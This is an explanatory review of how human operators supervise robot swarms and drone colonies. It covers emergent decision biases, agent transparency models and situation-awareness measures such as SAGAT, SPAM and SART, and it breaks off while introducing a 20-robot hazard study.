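# Situation awareness and human oversight of emergent behaviour in robot collectives

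## What is a robot collective, and why would a person oversee one?

A robot collective is a large group of simple robots that acts as a unit although no robot directs the others. Each robot follows a few rules, senses only what is near it, and exchanges messages only with nearby robots. Cody, Roundtree and Adams (2020), in *Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection*, set the minimum size at 50 robots. Engineers hope to use collectives for search and rescue, disaster response and environmental monitoring because a collective can keep working after losing some of its robots.

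Most designs copy animals. A swarm moves together through space, like a flock of starlings or a school of fish, though many authors use "swarm" for any collective. A colony pools information at a central place, the hub, and decides there as a group, like honeybees choosing a nest. The operator is the person who supervises the group and can influence it. An operator can often inspect the plan a single robot is about to carry out, but a collective has no such plan stored anywhere, because its behaviour comes from the combined effect of local rules.

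### How a flock forms

*Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) describes a widely used model of flocking in which each animal or robot reacts to its neighbours according to their distance. It moves away from neighbours that come too close (repulsion), turns to face the same way as those at a middle distance (orientation, or alignment), and moves towards those that are far off (attraction).

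Suppose a few dozen robots start out scattered and facing different directions. Attraction draws them together, repulsion keeps them from colliding, and alignment turns them until they all travel roughly the same way. If a robot at the edge then swerves round an obstacle, its neighbours align with it, their neighbours align with them, and the turn spreads through the flock. The robots move as a flock even though none of their rules refers to a flock or specifies its shape or direction.

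### How a colony decides

Honeybees looking for a new home are the usual model for colonies. A bee that finds a suitable cavity flies back and performs a waggle dance, a repeated figure whose angle and length indicate where the site is. The bee dances more circuits for a better site and so recruits more bees to inspect it. Those bees return and dance too, which makes recruitment self-reinforcing.

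In *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (*American Scientist*, 2006), Seeley, Visscher and Passino tested whether a swarm stops choosing between nest sites when the dancing bees agree or when there is a quorum, meaning a sufficient number of bees at one site. They worked on an island off Maine with almost no natural cavities. Given two equally good nest boxes, swarms took off while bees were still dancing strongly for both, so agreement was not necessary. Preparations for flight began once 15 or more bees were at one box together. The researchers then put five identical boxes side by side, which spread the visitors out and delayed the quorum. Swarms took 442 minutes on average to take off, compared with 196 minutes with a single box. Only four swarms took part, but all four were markedly slower with five boxes.

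The bees also choose well. When the same team offered four cramped boxes and a roomy one, nearly every swarm took the roomy box, even though scouts never found it first. No bee needs to compare the sites. According to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams* (2020), most bees in the hive never visit a site, and most of the others visit only one.

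Roboticists call the general task a best-of-n decision, in which the group must settle on the best of n options. In *The Best-of-n Problem in Robot Swarms*, Valentini, Ferrante and Dorigo (2017) give each option a quality, which the robots measure, and a cost, the average time a robot needs to sample that quality once. The robots do not measure this time, but it biases the decision by affecting how often they sample and report each option.

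### What counts as emergent

Emergent behaviour is a group-level pattern that arises from local rules and is not written into any single robot's program. There is little agreement on a more precise definition. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (Vega and Nowzari, 2025) distinguishes three grades. In nominal emergence, parts simply make up a whole, as in a clock; in the paper's formal version, the parts do not respond to one another. In weak emergence, the kind found in robot collectives, each part's next move depends on what the others do. The pattern still comes from the parts, but it is hard to trace how, as with a flock of starlings. Strong emergence would be a whole that could not be reduced to its parts even in principle, and the usual candidate is consciousness.

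Vega and Nowzari argue that the classification depends on the observer. Their example is six objects moving evenly round a circle. If the objects are all fixed to one turning frame, there is only one object and no emergence. If they are separate objects carried round by an outside force, the emergence is nominal. They could also be robots with a single crude sensor, each turning hard one way when it sees another robot ahead and hard the other way when it does not. This rule can produce the circle, and the emergence is then weak. Someone who sees only the positions cannot tell which case it is, so two observers with different background knowledge may classify the same motion differently.

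Some researchers disagree, holding that only the scale and scope of the observation matter, and others leave the observer's knowledge out of the definition. Their position has some merit, because how the six objects work doesn't depend on what anyone believes, and Vega and Nowzari's own formal definitions refer to how the objects work. The example does show, more narrowly, that identical motion can come from different mechanisms, which react differently to a disturbance. If one duck is taken off the merry-go-round, the rest keep their places, but if one reactive robot is removed, the others start to shift. This matters for oversight because an operator watching dots on a map has only the motion to go on.

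### Four colonies of 200 drones

Cody and colleagues used a simulated task, which Roundtree and colleagues also used, in which one human operator oversees the decisions of four colonies of 200 drones each. The four hubs stand 600 m apart in a square, and each colony searches up to 500 m from its hub. Each hub has four possible sites around it, at 150, 250 or 350 m, with values from 0.7 to 1.0. A drone judges a site's value with a 10% error. Each colony has to find the most valuable site within its range, move its hub there, and then choose again from the new position. The search areas overlap, so the operator also has to keep two colonies from moving to the same site.

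The simulated drones fly at 60 km/h for at least an hour, while many commercial drones of that speed last only about 25 minutes.

At any moment a drone is in one of four states:

- *Uncommitted* drones explore, or wait in the hub, where others can recruit them.
- *Favouring* drones support one site. They fly out to reassess it, and between flights they recruit in the hub.
- *Committed* drones have stopped deliberating. They stay in the hub and commit the drones they meet.
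- *Executing* drones fly to the chosen site, which becomes the new hub.

Roundtree and colleagues set the group-level threshold for committing to a site at 30% of the colony favouring it (60 drones), and the threshold for moving there at 50% (100 drones). In Cody and colleagues' model, each drone detects a quorum from the messages it receives rather than by counting the colony. It keeps a list of its last 15 messages and detects a quorum when all 15 came from drones in the same state supporting the same site.

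The deliberation before that point follows Reina, Valentini and colleagues (2015), in *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making*, who took it from honeybees. Write Ψ<sub>i</sub> for the share of the colony that supports site i, and Ψ<sub>U</sub> for the uncommitted share. Support then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\Psi_i}{dt} = \gamma_i \Psi_U - \alpha_i \Psi_i + \rho_i \Psi_i \Psi_U - \sum_{j \neq i} \sigma_j \Psi_i \Psi_j$$

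The terms stand, in order, for discovery by exploring drones, spontaneous abandonment, recruitment, and cross-inhibition, in which a drone that favours one site meets one that favours another and becomes uncommitted again. Recruitment grows with the support a site already has, so an early lead tends to widen.

### Why a near but poorer site wins

A colony might have to choose between two sites from the ends of the task's range. One site, Near, is 150 m from the hub and has a value of 0.7. The other, Far, is 350 m away and has a value of 1.0, so the colony should pick Far.

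Near is easier to discover because it is closer. In Cody and colleagues' original model, the chance of discovering a site falls slightly faster than in inverse proportion to its distance, so exploring drones would find a site at 150 m more than twice as readily as an equally good one at 350 m. Near's lower value offsets only part of this advantage.

Near's shorter trip adds to its lead. At 60 km/h, a drone takes 18 seconds to fly to Near and back, and 42 seconds to fly to Far and back. Drones recruit only in the hub, so, leaving aside the time spent there, Near's supporters get more than twice as many chances to recruit. This outweighs Far's higher value.

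Now suppose that Near has 20 supporters and Far has 10. The model sets the chance that an uncommitted drone in the hub joins a site at the site's value times its share of the colony:

$$P_{\text{Near}} = 0.7 \times \frac{20}{200} = 0.07, \qquad P_{\text{Far}} = 1.0 \times \frac{10}{200} = 0.05$$

The same two numbers determine inhibition, so Far's supporters also abandon it faster than Near's supporters abandon Near. Far would have the advantage if support were equal, but Near's lead of 15 supporters to 10 is enough to outweigh that. The lead then reinforces itself until Near reaches a quorum.

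Cody and colleagues simulated the original model without any human, ten times on each of 28 trials. The colonies chose the best site about 70% of the time when it was the closest and 6.8% of the time when it was the farthest. When it was the farthest, they often settled on a poor site nearby even after drones had discovered the best one.

This is why reading one drone's program does not reveal the outcome. All 200 drones run the same program, and every rule in it favours better sites. The difference between 70% and 7% comes from the map. *Information Exchange Design Patterns for Robot Swarm Foraging* (2018) notes that designers specify what the group should do but have to program single robots, and that the relation between the two is often opaque. Reina and colleagues did develop equations that closely matched simulated groups, but they needed a model of the whole group and the distances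 to the sites as well as the rules.

Other studies found the same bias under different conditions. Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, simulated 100 bee-like robots in ten environments. In eight of them, most robots either committed to the best site or got lost in traps. In the other two, an adequate site lay close to the hub and the best one farther away, and about 70% of the robots committed to a lesser site and fewer than 10% to the best. Traps and obstacles also stood near the better sites in those two environments, so the result cannot be attributed to distance alone. Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025), in *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, tested 50 small physical robots choosing between two floor colours, including cases where the worse option was easier to come across. Groups whose robots simply copied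 a neighbour's opinion often deadlocked under such a bias. Cross-inhibition worked under a much wider range of conditions.

Designers can correct for distance. Cody and colleagues' second model holds back drones that return from near sites and lets supporters of far sites send messages more often, in proportion to distance. In the example, Far's recruitment chance rises from 0.05 to about 0.12 and overtakes Near's. Accuracy on the difficult decisions rose to 64%, but those decisions took 5.8 minutes instead of 3.2. The correction also deals only with a distortion its designers foresaw.

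### What an operator adds, and by what means

Crandall and colleagues identify three jobs for a human operator: keeping the group's behaviour in line with the mission's purpose, which may change while the robots are out; telling the robots facts they cannot sense; and helping where the robots' rules do not suit the place. Barca (2026), in *A review of human swarm interaction*, adds that a person can take responsibility for high-risk decisions. In the two-site example, the operator has a modest advantage because each drone supports one site at a time, while the operator's map shows both sites with the colony's estimates of their value.

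The operator of the four colonies has three commands, and all of them go through the hub.

The *investigate* command turns ten uncommitted drones (5% of the colony) into supporters of a site the operator chooses, and the operator can repeat it. If the operator issues it once for Far, each site has 20 supporters, and Far's recruitment chance doubles to 0.10, compared with 0.07 for Near. Near's supporters still come home more often, so one command may not be enough.

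*Abandon* returns a site's supporters in the hub to the uncommitted state, and the colony then ignores that site unless the operator cancels the command.

*Decide* finalises the choice of a site, but works only once 30% of the colony favours that site. In Cody and colleagues' version, it commits only two drones, which then commit the rest by meeting them.

None of these commands steers a particular drone. Under direct control, the operator tells individual robots where to go, which is precise but hardly practical with 800 of them. To influence the group instead, the operator changes something the robots respond to and leaves the rest to their rules. Barca lists four ways to do this: choosing among ready-made behaviours, adjusting the parameters of the rules, altering the environment (with a virtual beacon, for instance), and guiding leader robots that the others follow. The last overlaps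 with direct control, since the operator may fly the leader by hand.

Crandall and colleagues imagine a hub under threat, where an operator places a beacon to draw the robots' search towards safety. If the beacon is too strong, the robots crowd around it and settle for a poor site nearby, but if it is too weak, they may choose an excellent site inside the danger zone. More generally, they expect that the more power the operator has, the more damage the operator's mistakes can do to a group that would otherwise tolerate faults. They sketch possible shapes for this trade-off but do not measure it.

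In supervision with occasional intervention, the colonies decide for themselves while the operator watches and steps in only when one of them is heading for the wrong site. Researchers call this being "on the loop", as opposed to "in the loop", where the person takes an active part in low-level decisions. Barca expects operators to move between the two. Cody and colleagues count an intervention whenever the operator orders a colony to abandon a site that already has the support of 10% of its drones. The operator has little time to intervene because, left alone, colonies running the original model finished a difficult decision in 3.2 minutes on average, including the flight to the new hub.

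## What does an operator need to know about a collective?

An operator who wants to stop a colony from settling on the wrong site needs to know more than where its drones are. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness, and most start from the account that the engineer Mica Endsley published in 1995. She defined it as a state of knowledge about a changing environment, with three levels: perceiving the elements that matter (level 1), comprehending what they mean together in light of the goal (level 2), and projecting what they will do in the near future (level 3).

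### The three levels in one colony

Take again the colony that is choosing between Near (value 0.7, 20 supporters) and the more distant Far (value 1.0, 10 supporters).

At the level of perception, the operator knows that the drones have found both sites, what value they report for each, how many favour each and how many are uncommitted. The operator also needs some idea of how much ground the drones have covered, because a site appears on the map only after a drone finds it, and the best one may still be missing.

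Comprehension means understanding that the colony is converging on the poorer site, and why, because the reason affects what the operator should do. If Far had few supporters because the drones had measured it and found it poor, the operator should leave the colony alone. Here, Far is behind because its supporters spend longer in the air and recruit less often, and a few extra supporters might correct that.

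Projection means expecting the colony to choose Near, knowing roughly when it will commit, and knowing what each command would change. The operator can send ten more drones to Far, send thirty, order the colony to abandon Near, or do nothing, so a forecast that assumes no intervention covers only one of the four options.

### Why a colony is harder to project than a drone

A single drone flying to Far will arrive in 21 seconds. The operator can read its destination from its flight plan, and a small error in estimating its speed produces a small error in predicting its arrival time. With a colony, small errors lead to much larger errors in the forecast.

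One cause is feedback, because support attracts more support. While Near has 20 supporters, Far has the higher recruitment chance only if it has more than 14, because 0.7 × 20 = 14. But Near's supporters also make 2.3 round trips in the time Far's supporters need for one. If drones spent no time in the hub, that would raise the tipping point from 14 to about 33. The true figure is between these two, depending on how long the drones stay in the hub, and the operator can't work it out from a map. Far gains on Near above the tipping point and falls further behind below it, so an error of a few drones can reverse the forecast. When giving commands, the operator also can't tell how many extra supporters Far needs.

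Thresholds also make the timing hard to judge. A drone detects a quorum only when its last 15 messages all agree. Assume for simplicity that 60 drones are listening in the hub and that each message is independent of the others. If 60% of the messages come from drones favouring Near, the chance that at least one drone detects a quorum at a given moment is about 3%. At 70% the chance is about 25%, and at 80% it is about 88%. Commitment then spreads from the first drone to detect a quorum, so an operator watching support climb steadily may see no change in the colony's behaviour for some time, and then find the decision nearly over.

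Even someone who knew the map and every rule could not predict a colony's choice with certainty, because runs differ by chance in which site a drone finds first, how far off its reading of the site's value is, and which other drones it meets in the hub. When the best site was the farthest, Cody and colleagues' original colonies still occasionally picked it, so that person could have predicted only that such a colony would probably choose badly. Methods exist for computing these odds, but an operator cannot work them out by eye for four colonies at once.

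### Transparency, awareness and explanation

The operator of a remote collective learns about it only through an interface, so awareness depends on what the interface shows. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report from the US Army Research Laboratory, defines transparency as the degree to which an interface lets an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. Here, an "agent" is a robot or a piece of software that acts with some independence.

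Other researchers define transparency differently. Roundtree and colleagues list definitions of it as a communication, a process, a method, a mechanism, a property, an emergent characteristic, an explanation and a quality. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes it as the operator's awareness of the agent. On that definition, the claim that transparency improves awareness could not be false, so no experiment could test it.

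It is clearer to treat transparency as a property of the system and awareness as a property of the operator. If a display plainly shows that Near is pulling ahead while the operator is busy with another colony, the system is transparent but the operator is unaware. Conversely, an operator who has seen near sites win before might guess the outcome from a bare map. An explanation is narrower than transparency because it gives a reason for something, such as "Near is gaining because its supporters return sooner". The operator could accept that reason and still not know whether Near will win. Hepworth, Baxter and colleagues make a similar distinction for swarms in *Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture*, with transparency as the overarching concept and interpretability, explainability and predictability under it.

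### The SAT model

Chen and colleagues turned Endsley's levels into a checklist for designers, the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. At level 1, the interface shows the agent's current state, its goals and intentions, and the actions it proposes. At level 2, it shows the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints the agent considered. At level 3, it shows the consequences the agent predicts, the likelihood of success or failure, and how uncertain those predictions are.

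In Endsley's theory, projection depends on comprehension, which depends on perception. Chen and colleagues instead treat their levels as separate kinds of information, and a designer may leave one out. They suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its predicted result. Nobody had tested that suggestion when Bhaskara reviewed the field three years later.

Chen and colleagues want operators to accept an agent's advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong, not simply to trust the agent more. An operator who learns from a transparent display that an agent is unreliable should trust it less.

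The model fits a collective awkwardly because it assumes an agent with goals, reasons and predictions of its own. The level 1 information about a colony exists but is spread across 200 drones, so the system has to combine it. Level 2 is harder because no drone has a reason for the colony's drift towards Near. The drift results from flight times and recruitment, so a designer who wants to show a reason has to derive it from a model of the whole group. At level 3, no drone predicts which site the colony will choose. Designers have to compute the prediction separately, and it can be wrong even when every drone is working properly.

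A later version of the model, in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), makes transparency two-way, so that the agent also receives the human's goals, reasoning and projections. The drones in the four-colony task can receive very little of this information. They respond to the commands *investigate*, *abandon* and *decide*, so an operator who knows that Far lies in a danger zone can order them away from it but cannot tell them why.

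### Do the levels help?

An early test of the SAT levels used a single robot. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, asked 45 college students to monitor a simulated ground vehicle travelling with a squad of soldiers. They divided the students at random into three groups of 15:

- Group 1 saw icons for four of the vehicle's resources, such as its battery and communications, coloured green, yellow or red.
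- Group 2 also saw zones on the map where terrain, shelling or radio conditions would help or hinder the vehicle.
- Group 3 saw all of that, plus the expected state of each resource at the end of the route and an indication of which zones were uncertain.

Each student went through six scenarios and answered eight questions about the vehicle three times per scenario. Group 1 could not see the zones, so the researchers compared all three groups only on questions that did not depend on seeing them. Across four such questions, the groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76% correct. The groups differed in an overall statistical test, but no two groups differed reliably on any single question.

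The zones appeared to help with questions about the zones. When asked why a resource had fallen, group 1 scored 31%, group 2 scored 86% and group 3 scored 79%. However, group 1 was easy to outscore because it had no way of seeing the answer. Groups 2 and 3 differed only in the projections and the uncertainty, and the researchers found no difference in awareness between them. When asked which parts of the display had been useful, 12 of the 15 people in group 3 named the current-status icons and none named the predicted-status icons.

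This is weak evidence against showing predictions. Groups of 15 are small, and Boyce and colleagues regard the experiment as a pilot. None of the eight questions was about what would happen next, so the experiment could not have detected an improvement in projection. The students also had little use for a forecast, because they watched without controlling anything.

Selkowitz and colleagues, working on the same kind of robot, did test whether operators could predict its future state. Every participant tried four displays, and the experimenters used SAGAT, which involves freezing the task to question the operator. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, people predicted the robot's future state better when the display included projections than when it showed only the robot's status, or its status and reasoning. Adding uncertainty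 brought no further gain. Oddly, the projections also modestly improved comprehension of the robot's reasons, while Bhaskara reports no such gain from adding the reasons themselves. Information designed for one level of awareness can evidently help at another, perhaps because seeing where an action leads makes its purpose easier to guess.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, studied decisions instead of awareness. Their participants directed several unmanned vehicles with the help of a software agent that recommended two plans for each mission, one as its first choice. In three of the eight missions, the first choice was wrong because the agent lacked some facts. Bhaskara reports that participants who saw only the basic plan accepted good recommendations about 76% of the time and rejected bad ones about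 55% of the time. When the agent's reasons were added, these figures rose to 87% and 67%. Adding what the agent was uncertain about barely changed the acceptance of good recommendations (89%) but raised the rejection of bad ones to 81%. Neither response time nor workload increased.

That last gain is the most encouraging result for oversight, because rejecting a bad recommendation is the closest thing in these experiments to stopping a colony from moving to Near. But it came from an agent that had reasons to display and could list its own doubts, and someone would have to compute both for a colony.

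### From one machine to a swarm

Roundtree, Goodrich and Adams (2019), in *Transparency*, asked what swarm designers could learn from this work on single machines. They collected the factors that influence transparency or are influenced by it, and looked at how those factors relate. They point out that earlier research on transparency in human-swarm systems assumed perfect communication. Real systems will fall short of that because people can take in only limited information about many robots, emergent behaviour varies with the environment, and radio links have limited bandwidth.

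Roundtree and colleagues later used part of this work as a map of linked factors. Five relate directly to transparency: explainability, usability, performance, information and understanding. The first three have the most links to other factors. Link counts show how often the literature connects two ideas but don't measure how strongly one affects the other, so the map is best used as a checklist.

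Other factors act through those five, including the timing, frequency and quantity of information, the operator's abilities, the limits of the system, and the demands of the task and surroundings. Controls matter too, because seeing that Near is about to win is of little use to an operator who has no effective command against it. Awareness and workload are treated as outcomes that a poor display makes worse.

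The same researchers found three common ways of making a system more transparent. Designers can train the operators, follow principles of visual design, or add features such as status reports, feedback and planning tools. Work on collectives has concentrated on visual design and features. Most experimenters trained people only to use their particular interface and did not compare kinds of training.

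Showing every drone would not give an operator the most transparent display. The four-colony task has 800 drones, and an operator who gave each one half a second would need 6 minutes and 40 seconds to look at them all. A colony running the original model finishes a difficult decision in about half that time, so the first observations would be useless by the end of the round. The operator would also have to add the drones up, because each site's share of the colony predicts the outcome, and no single drone displays it.

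Adding even a small amount of information can also do harm. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which people guided a convoy with advice from a software agent called RoboLeader. Some participants were told only that it recommended a new route. Others also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and they followed bad advice less often. Another group saw the reason and how old the fog report was, and they went along with the agent about as readily as those who had seen no reason. An hour-old report of fog is hard to interpret because the fog may have lifted.

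In another of Wright's experiments, which Bhaskara summarises, participants chose routes for a team of soldiers and a robot. Those who saw predictions of how each route would affect overall resource use burned more fuel than those who saw only the reasoning, though battery use did not differ. Most of the studies in Bhaskara's review found no increase in the workload people reported, so an operator may not notice when a display has begun to hinder them.

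For a colony, the closest equivalent to the age of the fog report would be a raw count of messages or a list of recent defections from Far. Both would be accurate, but an operator could take either as a sign that Far is a bad site.

### Does "awareness" explain anything?

Some researchers doubt that situation awareness is a useful concept. John Flach warned in 1995 that it invites circular reasoning. Suppose a colony moves to Near while the operator does nothing. If an investigator blames a loss of awareness, and the only evidence for that loss is that the operator did nothing, the investigator has renamed the failure without explaining it.

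Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring awareness separately, before the outcome is known, and testing whether it predicts what the operator does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concept of situation awareness in 2008, arguing that it differs from attention, memory, workload and the decisions people make. They asked that such theories specify when they explain more of the variation in performance and when they explain less.

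The research on transparency has only partly met that standard. Only one of the five studies that Bhaskara reviewed measured awareness. Mercado and colleagues showed that people made better choices with a more transparent agent, but not that better understanding was the reason. Later work measured both awareness and performance. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship navigators interpret information from an autonomous system that avoids collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected awareness and task performance in such a setting, but not workload. These results don't establish whether the change in awareness caused the change in performance, because a clearer display could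 improve each independently. A better test would compare people who use the same display and check whether those with more accurate awareness also intervene better.

A different objection is that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and machines. Neville Stanton and colleagues took this view when they proposed distributed situation awareness in 2006. Each part of the system holds some of the relevant information, and the right piece has to reach the right place in time. The four colonies fit this description well. A drone holds its own estimate of a site and its last 15 messages, the interface holds the totals, and the operator knows what the mission is for.

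Endsley argues in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015) that her critics' objections rest on misreadings of her model. She denies that its levels form a fixed sequence from perception to projection. An operator who already suspects that Near will win may look for Far's numbers, in which case projection guides perception. She also compares distributed awareness and other rival accounts with the existing models of awareness in individuals and teams. Her own framework had included teams from the start, with each member needing the awareness that their part of the job requires.

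She is defending her own theory, but Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, strongly endorses the concept and agrees with her about the fallacies. He also separates awareness from choice and action, which matters when judging an operator by results. An operator in charge of four colonies may see that one is heading for Near and let it go because another is about to make a worse mistake. Wickens singles out projection as both important and difficult.

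For a collective, the distributed view is a good guide to design because it directs attention to whether the drones' information reaches the operator in time. Calling the colony itself "aware" is less useful, since its drones can together have all the facts needed to prefer Far while the colony moves to Near, and only the operator can recognise that as a mistake. Endsley's levels describe what the operator has to know.

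The disagreement has practical consequences for testing. Endsley discusses another rival, the situated view, in which people leave much of the information they need in the display and look it up when they want it. An operator who cannot recall Far's support after the screen goes blank may still know exactly where to find it, and researchers disagree about whether a test should count that as awareness.

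## How is an operator's situation awareness measured?

Some tests of situation awareness give an operator credit for knowing where to look for information, while others don't. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, lists 38 measurement tools. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Mantua, 2023) notes that new systems under test commonly have to maintain or improve their users' situation awareness, although testers have no standard way to measure it.

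The main choice is between probes and ratings. A probe is a question with a checkable answer that the experimenter asks the operator during the task. A rating is the operator's own judgement of how aware they were.

### From goals to questions

To write probes, researchers usually begin with a goal-directed task analysis. The analyst lists the operator's goals, divides them into sub-goals, and writes down the decisions each sub-goal involves. For each decision, the analyst lists the information the operator needs, sorts it into perception, comprehension and projection, and turns each item into a question.

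For the colony choosing between Near and Far, the goal is to move to the most valuable site within range. One sub-goal is to keep the colony from settling on Near, and the decision is whether to send Far more supporters. Three probes, one per level, might be:

- *Perception:* How many drones favour Near now: fewer than 15, 15 to 29, 30 to 59, or 60 or more?
- *Comprehension:* Is the site with the most supporters the most valuable one the colony has found?
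- *Projection:* If you give no further commands, which site will be the first to reach 60 supporters?

The experimenter can check the first two answers against the simulator's record. The third is harder to check, because the operator may well give a command when the task resumes, and the record then won't show what the colony would have done without it. One solution is to save the state of the simulation and run copies of it with no operator. The copies will differ by chance. If Near reaches 60 first in 95 of 100 runs, the experimenter can fairly mark "Near" as correct. If it does so in only 55, a wrong answer is weak evidence about the operator's awareness, and the experimenter should drop the question or ask for a probability.

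Choosing a probe takes judgement, although scoring it is objective. *Measuring Situation Awareness* cites a complaint that the instructions for goal-directed task analysis are too abstract to follow without ambiguity. Two careful analysts could therefore write different tests for the same task.

### Freezing the task: SAGAT

Endsley introduced the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) in 1988. The experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the display, asks a set of questions and then resumes the task. The score is the percentage of correct answers, preferably calculated separately for each level of situation awareness.

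*Measuring Situation Awareness* collects the usual advice, which is to wait at least three minutes before the first freeze and leave three to six minutes between freezes. Each freeze should last no more than two minutes and contain about 10 to 15 questions. This timetable suits a long flight better than a colony's decision. Cody and colleagues' original colonies finished a difficult decision in 3.2 minutes on average, so an experimenter who waited three minutes would usually miss most of the deliberation. The experimenter could instead skip the first decision of a session and place freezes at different stages of later ones.

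SAGAT also requires a task that can be paused. An experimenter can pause a drone simulation while the operator answers 14 questions, but real drones would keep flying and using up their batteries.

### Asking while the task runs: SPAM

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the operator answers questions while the task continues and the display stays visible. *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance in En Route Air Traffic Controllers* (Durso, Hackworth and colleagues, 1999) tried the method on 12 air traffic control instructors handling simulated traffic. When a controller picked up the telephone, an experimenter read out a question with two possible answers, such as which of two aircraft was lower. A timer ran from the question to the reply. Controllers took almost 10 seconds to pick up the telephone and another 4 seconds to answer the question.

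Researchers treat the first delay as a sign of workload, because a busy operator is slow to accept a question. They treat the second as a sign of awareness, because an operator who remembers the answer replies at once, one who knows where to look takes slightly longer, and one who has lost track has to search. Unlike SAGAT, SPAM therefore gives credit for knowing where to find Far's support.

With SPAM, response speed matters more than accuracy because operators can look up the answers. Strybel, Vu and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the Situation Awareness of Pilots Engaged in Self Spacing*, tested 13 pilots who had to keep a set distance behind another aircraft in a simulator. Pilots who answered slowly also varied their aircraft's speed more (a correlation of 0.28), which the researchers took as a sign of poorer flying. The percentage of correct answers was unrelated to this variation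 in speed.

SPAM lets operators put off a question until things are quiet, so their answers may overstate their awareness at busy moments. A question can also change the awareness it is meant to measure, since an operator asked "Is Far gaining on Near?" while looking at a live map may check Far for the first time.

### Rating oneself: SART

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) dates from a 1989 NATO symposium, whose papers appeared as AGARD's *Situational Awareness in Aerospace Operations*. After the task, operators rate ten aspects of it from 1 (low) to 7 (high). Three concern the demands on their attention (D): how unstable, complex and variable the situation was. Four concern the attention they could supply (S): their arousal, concentration, division of attention and spare capacity. The remaining three concern their understanding (U): how much information they had, how good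 it was, and how familiar the situation felt. The score is

$$\text{SART} = U - (D - S)$$

Suppose an operator rates demand 5, 6 and 5 (D = 16), supply 5, 6, 4 and 3 (S = 18), and understanding 4, 5 and 4 (U = 13). The score is U − (D − S) = 13 − (16 − 18) = 15, on a scale from −14 to 46.

If the same operator oversees a calmer colony and rates its demands at 3, 3 and 3, with every other rating unchanged, the score rises to 13 − (9 − 18) = 22, although the operator reports no better understanding. SART thus includes workload in its measure of awareness. The two are related in practice. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. But studying that relationship requires a measure of awareness that does not include workload.

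SART is cheap and works with real robots as well as simulated ones. But it cannot reveal what operators don't know they are missing. For example, an operator who forgets that the best site might still be undiscovered may rate the information as excellent.

### How the three tests compare

The evidence suggests that freezing a task to ask questions, as SAGAT does, is less disruptive than asking them by telephone while the task continues, as SPAM does. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Endsley found that SPAM harmed performance or raised workload in 6 of 15 studies, while none of 11 studies found such harm from SAGAT. Strybel and colleagues likewise found that pilots held a less steady speed during SPAM sessions than during SAGAT sessions. This is likely because pilots have to fly while answering SPAM questions but have nothing else to do during a freeze. Some participants still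 find freezes disruptive, and even if performance doesn't suffer, the questions may teach operators what to watch for when the task resumes.

SAGAT relies more on memory. Endsley's analysis found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory, which suggests that the scores don't mostly reflect how good a person's memory is, which would be a serious flaw. A narrower problem remains because people don't bother to memorise what they can see. Durso and colleagues mention that controllers are sometimes surprisingly poor at SAGAT questions about information normally on their screens.

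SAGAT has a better record than SPAM on sensitivity, meaning whether a test detects a difference that researchers expect to find. SAGAT detected the expected difference in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that followed the recommended procedure. SPAM's rate was 64%. These figures come from Endsley, who invented SAGAT, although other researchers ran many of the studies. Studies that find no difference are also less likely to be published, which would inflate any test's detection rate.

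Most of the studies that *Measuring Situation Awareness* covers found no significant correlation between SART ratings and probe scores. SART ratings do correlate with workload and confidence. Because operators fill in SART afterwards, a good result can lead them to remember being more aware than they were. In the study by Durso and colleagues, controllers rated their awareness at an average of 45 out of 51 on a simplified version of SART, and those who said they understood the traffic better left more work undone.

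Confidence is still worth measuring because an operator who knows they have lost track of a colony can check it, while one who wrongly believes it is heading for Far has no reason to look again. Asking "How sure are you?" after each probe would distinguish the two, which neither a probe score nor a SART score can do alone.

Physiological measures would not require questions or ratings, but researchers have rarely tried them with swarm operators. One experiment used SAGAT and electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity, while delays and lost data degraded the operators' link to a swarm. It did not test whether either measure was related to performance. In other fields, workload and stress also affect physiological signals, so a change in brain activity is at best indirect evidence of awareness.

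### Twenty robots and three kinds of hazard

Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) at UNSW Canberra ran the fullest test of these methods on a swarm. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, they asked 31 people to help 20 simulated robots find a target in a 120 m by 120 m arena. The target gives off a signal that weakens with the square of the distance. Each robot measures the signal, shares the best position it has found with robots in range, and heads towards the better positions. The robots can find the target without help, but they cannot detect hazards, and a robot that enters one stops working.

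The operator's job was to protect the robots from hazards. Messages on a tablet gave the hazards' locations, and the operator tapped those squares on a map so that the robots would avoid them. The operator could also swipe across the screen to push nearby robots in one direction. Distributed hazards appeared in random squares, moving hazards shifted from one square to the next, and spreading hazards grew outwards like a fire.

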